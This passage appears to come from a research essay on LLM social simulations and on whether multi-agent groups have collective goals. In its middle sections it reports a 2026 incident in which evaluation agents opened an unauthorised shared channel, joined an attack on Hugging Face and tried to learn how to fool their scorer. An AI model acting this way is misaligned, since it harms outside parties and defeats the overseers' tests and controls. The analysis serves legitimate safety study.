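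Later work has not settled the matter. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims to what current models can support, mainly because the agents tend to act as an "average persona". Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) call for robustness audits in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In October 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* still called the methods for validating such simulations "nascent", and cited the same two complaints, that agents drift towards a generic average and that results change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. It also discusses how much behaviour to leave to the language model and how much to write as rules. This choice could help with questions about goals, because it is easier to find out where a pattern came from when more of the society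 runs on rules.

The main defence of these simulations is *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It cites a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects after adjustment for measurement error. In another project, researchers built 1,052 agents from interviews with real people, and the agents predicted those people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

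This evidence is strong, but it concerns individuals answering questions. A simulation could be accurate about every member of a group and still be wrong about the group, because small tendencies grow when agents react to each other. In the naming game, for example, groups kept settling on the same letter although their members began with no clear preference.

Anthis and colleagues also list five unsolved problems, three of which affect any claim about group goals, including sycophancy and a lack of diversity. Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, can look like cooperation when agents treat each other as users. A lack of diversity makes copies of one model seem to agree. In a game where players name a number from 11 to 20 and win a bonus for naming exactly one less than their opponent, language models almost always said 19 or 20, while people's answers varied widely around a median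 of 17.

The third is what they call alienness, where a model matches human behaviour on the surface but may arrive at it in a way no human would. Someone using a simulation to forecast a survey may not mind, provided the forecast is right. But saying that a group has a goal is a claim about why it acts as it does, and matching behaviour is not enough to establish that.

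## Groups of agents with a demanding shared task

Agents on Moltbook may have influenced each other so little because nothing they could gain required them to work together. Simon (2026) argues this in *The Crowd in the Machine* by comparing Moltbook with two incidents from the same year in which agents did organise themselves.

### The shared-task hypothesis

Simon writes that Moltbook gave its agents instructions and a place to post, but no outside task that their interaction had to serve. In the two incidents, OpenAI had set agents to work separately on hard tasks, with something at stake and no permitted way of contacting each other. In one, agents on timed research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a disused wiki, probably the one on which De Marzo and colleagues measured copying. In the other, a security evaluation in July 2026, agents divided up work and reached results that the investigators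 think none could have reached alone.

Simon compares this with what people do when ordinary communication fails after an earthquake or an attack. They gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups, and settle on conventions such as a common hashtag. Simon finds counterparts to all of these in the agents' records, and suggests that the main difference from Moltbook is whether a society's members are "at leisure or under duress".

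Simon acknowledges that duress alone is not enough. Silo-Bench tests groups on problems where each agent holds only part of the information. In more than 1,600 runs, agents talked a lot but often failed to combine what they knew, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest problems.

The hypothesis is about when agents coordinate and does not settle whether the group has a goal. Simon thinks the July agents are better described as individuals responding in a range of ways than as a single actor.

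### What the July agents wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the July case from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

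By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the way the instructions required, and agents given such tasks looked for another way to pass. They also wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The table shows the reasons a language model found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

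| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels, but if they are roughly right, nearly every agent wanted for itself what the group was looking for. A group goal is then largely unnecessary for predicting the attack, because an agent that can't pass alone and sees hundreds of others working on the same obstacle has its own reason to join them. *Mean field games*, a branch of game theory, describes crowds in this way, with each player responding to the overall behavior of the others. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the July case as its worked example.

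### How the case does on the other four questions

The case passes the interaction test more clearly than anything on Moltbook. When one agent posted a breakthrough and another confirmed it, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose within hours from about a fifth to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that were out of reach for even a very long-running agent of similar ability. They add that it is hard to judge how difficult these milestones were, and that by the end of the period they studied, the group had not achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

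There is also some evidence of correction. The agents tried several routes to that aim, and hundreds switched when a new one looked promising. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and more time left. Then, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that a language model had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity dropped sharply, but by the next day the remaining agents had returned to an earlier line of work, and at least one new coordinator was directing others. No simulated town has shown this much resilience. However, each remaining agent still had its own task to pass, so it had the same reason to continue as before.

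The wish to pass was seeded, but the joint effort was emergent, since nobody had told the agents to work together and their instructions allowed only one method of solving each task. Training may have contributed, though. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and Simon reports that OpenAI itself attributes their habit of opening unauthorised channels to such training. When *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, added one line to the prompt saying that the agent had learned in training to collaborate effectively, agents asked others for help much more often. This is crude evidence, as the study says, because telling agents that they were trained to collaborate may not affect them in the same way as training them.

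The July case is one evaluation at one company, OpenAI. The agents on the wiki also came from OpenAI, and Simon warns against counting the two incidents as independent replications.

### A thousand copies or one group

About 95 per cent of the agents in the July case ran on a single internal research model. If a thousand copies of a model each get a task they can't finish, they will probably all look for a way round it, and many will find the same one. They would look like a group heading in one direction, although each would have done the same alone. This explains some of the July pattern, since agents came up with the same way of sorting their messages without having seen it used. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise points out that finding a shared board does not explain how the agents first converged on it.

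At the start, OpenAI gave each agent its own task, but all the agents faced the same obstacle, the scorer. To tell a group with a shared aim from many copies with the same problem, researchers have to look for behaviour that an agent's instructions and its own situation would not produce.

The agents' division of labour is some evidence of a collective goal. The founder's successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Others specialised in parts of the attack, and the agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. Riedl's prompts asked agents to complement one another, but no prompt did so here. A copy that happened to read a different message took a different job, so its behaviour could not be predicted from its prompt alone. However, self-interested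 traders also divide their labour, so the roles show that the agents depended on one another but not what each of them was trying to achieve.

Behaviour that helps the group but hurts an agent's own task is better evidence of a collective goal, because an agent trying only to pass should refuse to do it. Some of the July agents ran experiments likely to end their runs so that others could use the results. One wrote that it would never see the outcome but that helping was altruistic. As Simon cautions, such a statement may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

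Volunteers also often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, and many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One with plenty of time left hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero". Agents with more to lose could decide differently. The agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own because it risked failing its task.

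Obedience is another possible explanation, since Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. One volunteer reasoned that it should "obey collective" when it first promised to run an experiment, and when it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep the promise. This looks a lot like the politeness that filled Isabella's diary in Smallville. The case for a collective goal would be more convincing if an agent with a good chance of passing had given up that chance without being asked.

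### The 500 who did not join

If about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, about 500 did not, but most of those probably never faced the choice. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. That leaves at most about 50 that had ample time to join and didn't. The other 450 or so must have stopped earlier, arrived later or been on the board only briefly.

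One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Simon also cites OpenAI as saying that some agents "walked away". But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did, even though agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task.

Near-unanimity among copies of one model doesn't require the strong discipline or deeply felt cause it would suggest among 533 people, since almost all the copies would share a disposition to join in such circumstances. The flu article kept the residents of Smallville at home in much the same way, though the July agents were also reacting to each other's posts.

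### Limits of the evidence

Simon searched published accounts for behaviour that matched concepts from disaster research. This method finds similarities well but is poor at showing whether they share a cause. People in an earthquake may lose their homes and neighbours, whereas an agent risks a failed test. As Simon acknowledges, the similar behaviour could come from human forums and wikis in the models' training data, without the agents being in anything like a disaster.

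Wijk and colleagues relied on language models for most of their reading of the record, and they warn that the models may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say that the report notes any omission important to their conclusions.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. The July agents differed from Moltbook's in their model, their training and how long they ran, since many ran continuously for days while Moltbook's ran only now and then to post. Any of these could explain the difference in behavior. The reported cases are also a biased sample, because agents that have a hard task and a possible channel but ignore each other do not make the news. Even in July, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used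 the board. The investigators say that the agents that looked for other ways to pass were usually those with impossible tasks. Counting how many agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks used the board would be a useful first test of the hypothesis, and OpenAI presumably has the data.

### Changing only the task

A proper test would keep the model, prompts, channel and time limit the same and vary only whether the task needs a partner. No study from 2026 seems to have done this, but Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, built most of the setup it would need. They gave four agents a shared store for notes, which the prompt presented as part of each agent's own workspace, and did not tell them that other agents existed. Two of the agents each had half of one problem and were not given the other half. For example, one had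 to add up the digits of 659838 (39), the other had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and both had to report the product, 1,326.

When the four agents shared the store, both partners got the right answer in 49 of 50 worlds, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded. The result also depended on an ordinary sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that sentence, the number of worlds in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell from 50 to one.

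These pairs reached a joint result that neither partner could have reached alone, but each partner only needed to want its own answer. Simon's contrast with Moltbook could therefore be entirely right about coordination without being evidence that the agents have collective goals.

Abrahamsson and colleagues varied the store and the wording, but every world had the same mix of tasks. Researchers could easily add the missing condition by giving both partners both numbers, so that each can finish alone. If the partners then stopped using each other's notes, the need for a partner would be driving the coordination. If they read and wrote as much as before, the habit would come from the model or the prompt. Researchers could also run both versions with and without a penalty for failing, to separate the effect of needing a partner from the effect of pressure.

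Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) show in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that such matched comparisons are feasible for real incidents. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control that lacked only the reported cause. Agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent of control runs.

Two other studies varied the pressure on agents. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, agents almost stopped giving each other energy once they no longer needed it to stay in the game, which fits Simon's emphasis on stakes. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) changed how much agents had to spend to survive while holding resources constant, but its main comparison has only six runs at five levels of pressure. Neither study varied whether the agents needed each other to finish a task.

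A test for a collective goal would need one more step, in which an agent that had secured its own answer could choose to give up some of its score to help the others, without any message asking it to. Agents that had cooperated only because they needed a partner would not help. If agents kept helping, and did so more often after a shared task than after one they could finish alone, their own aims would no longer be enough to explain their behavior.
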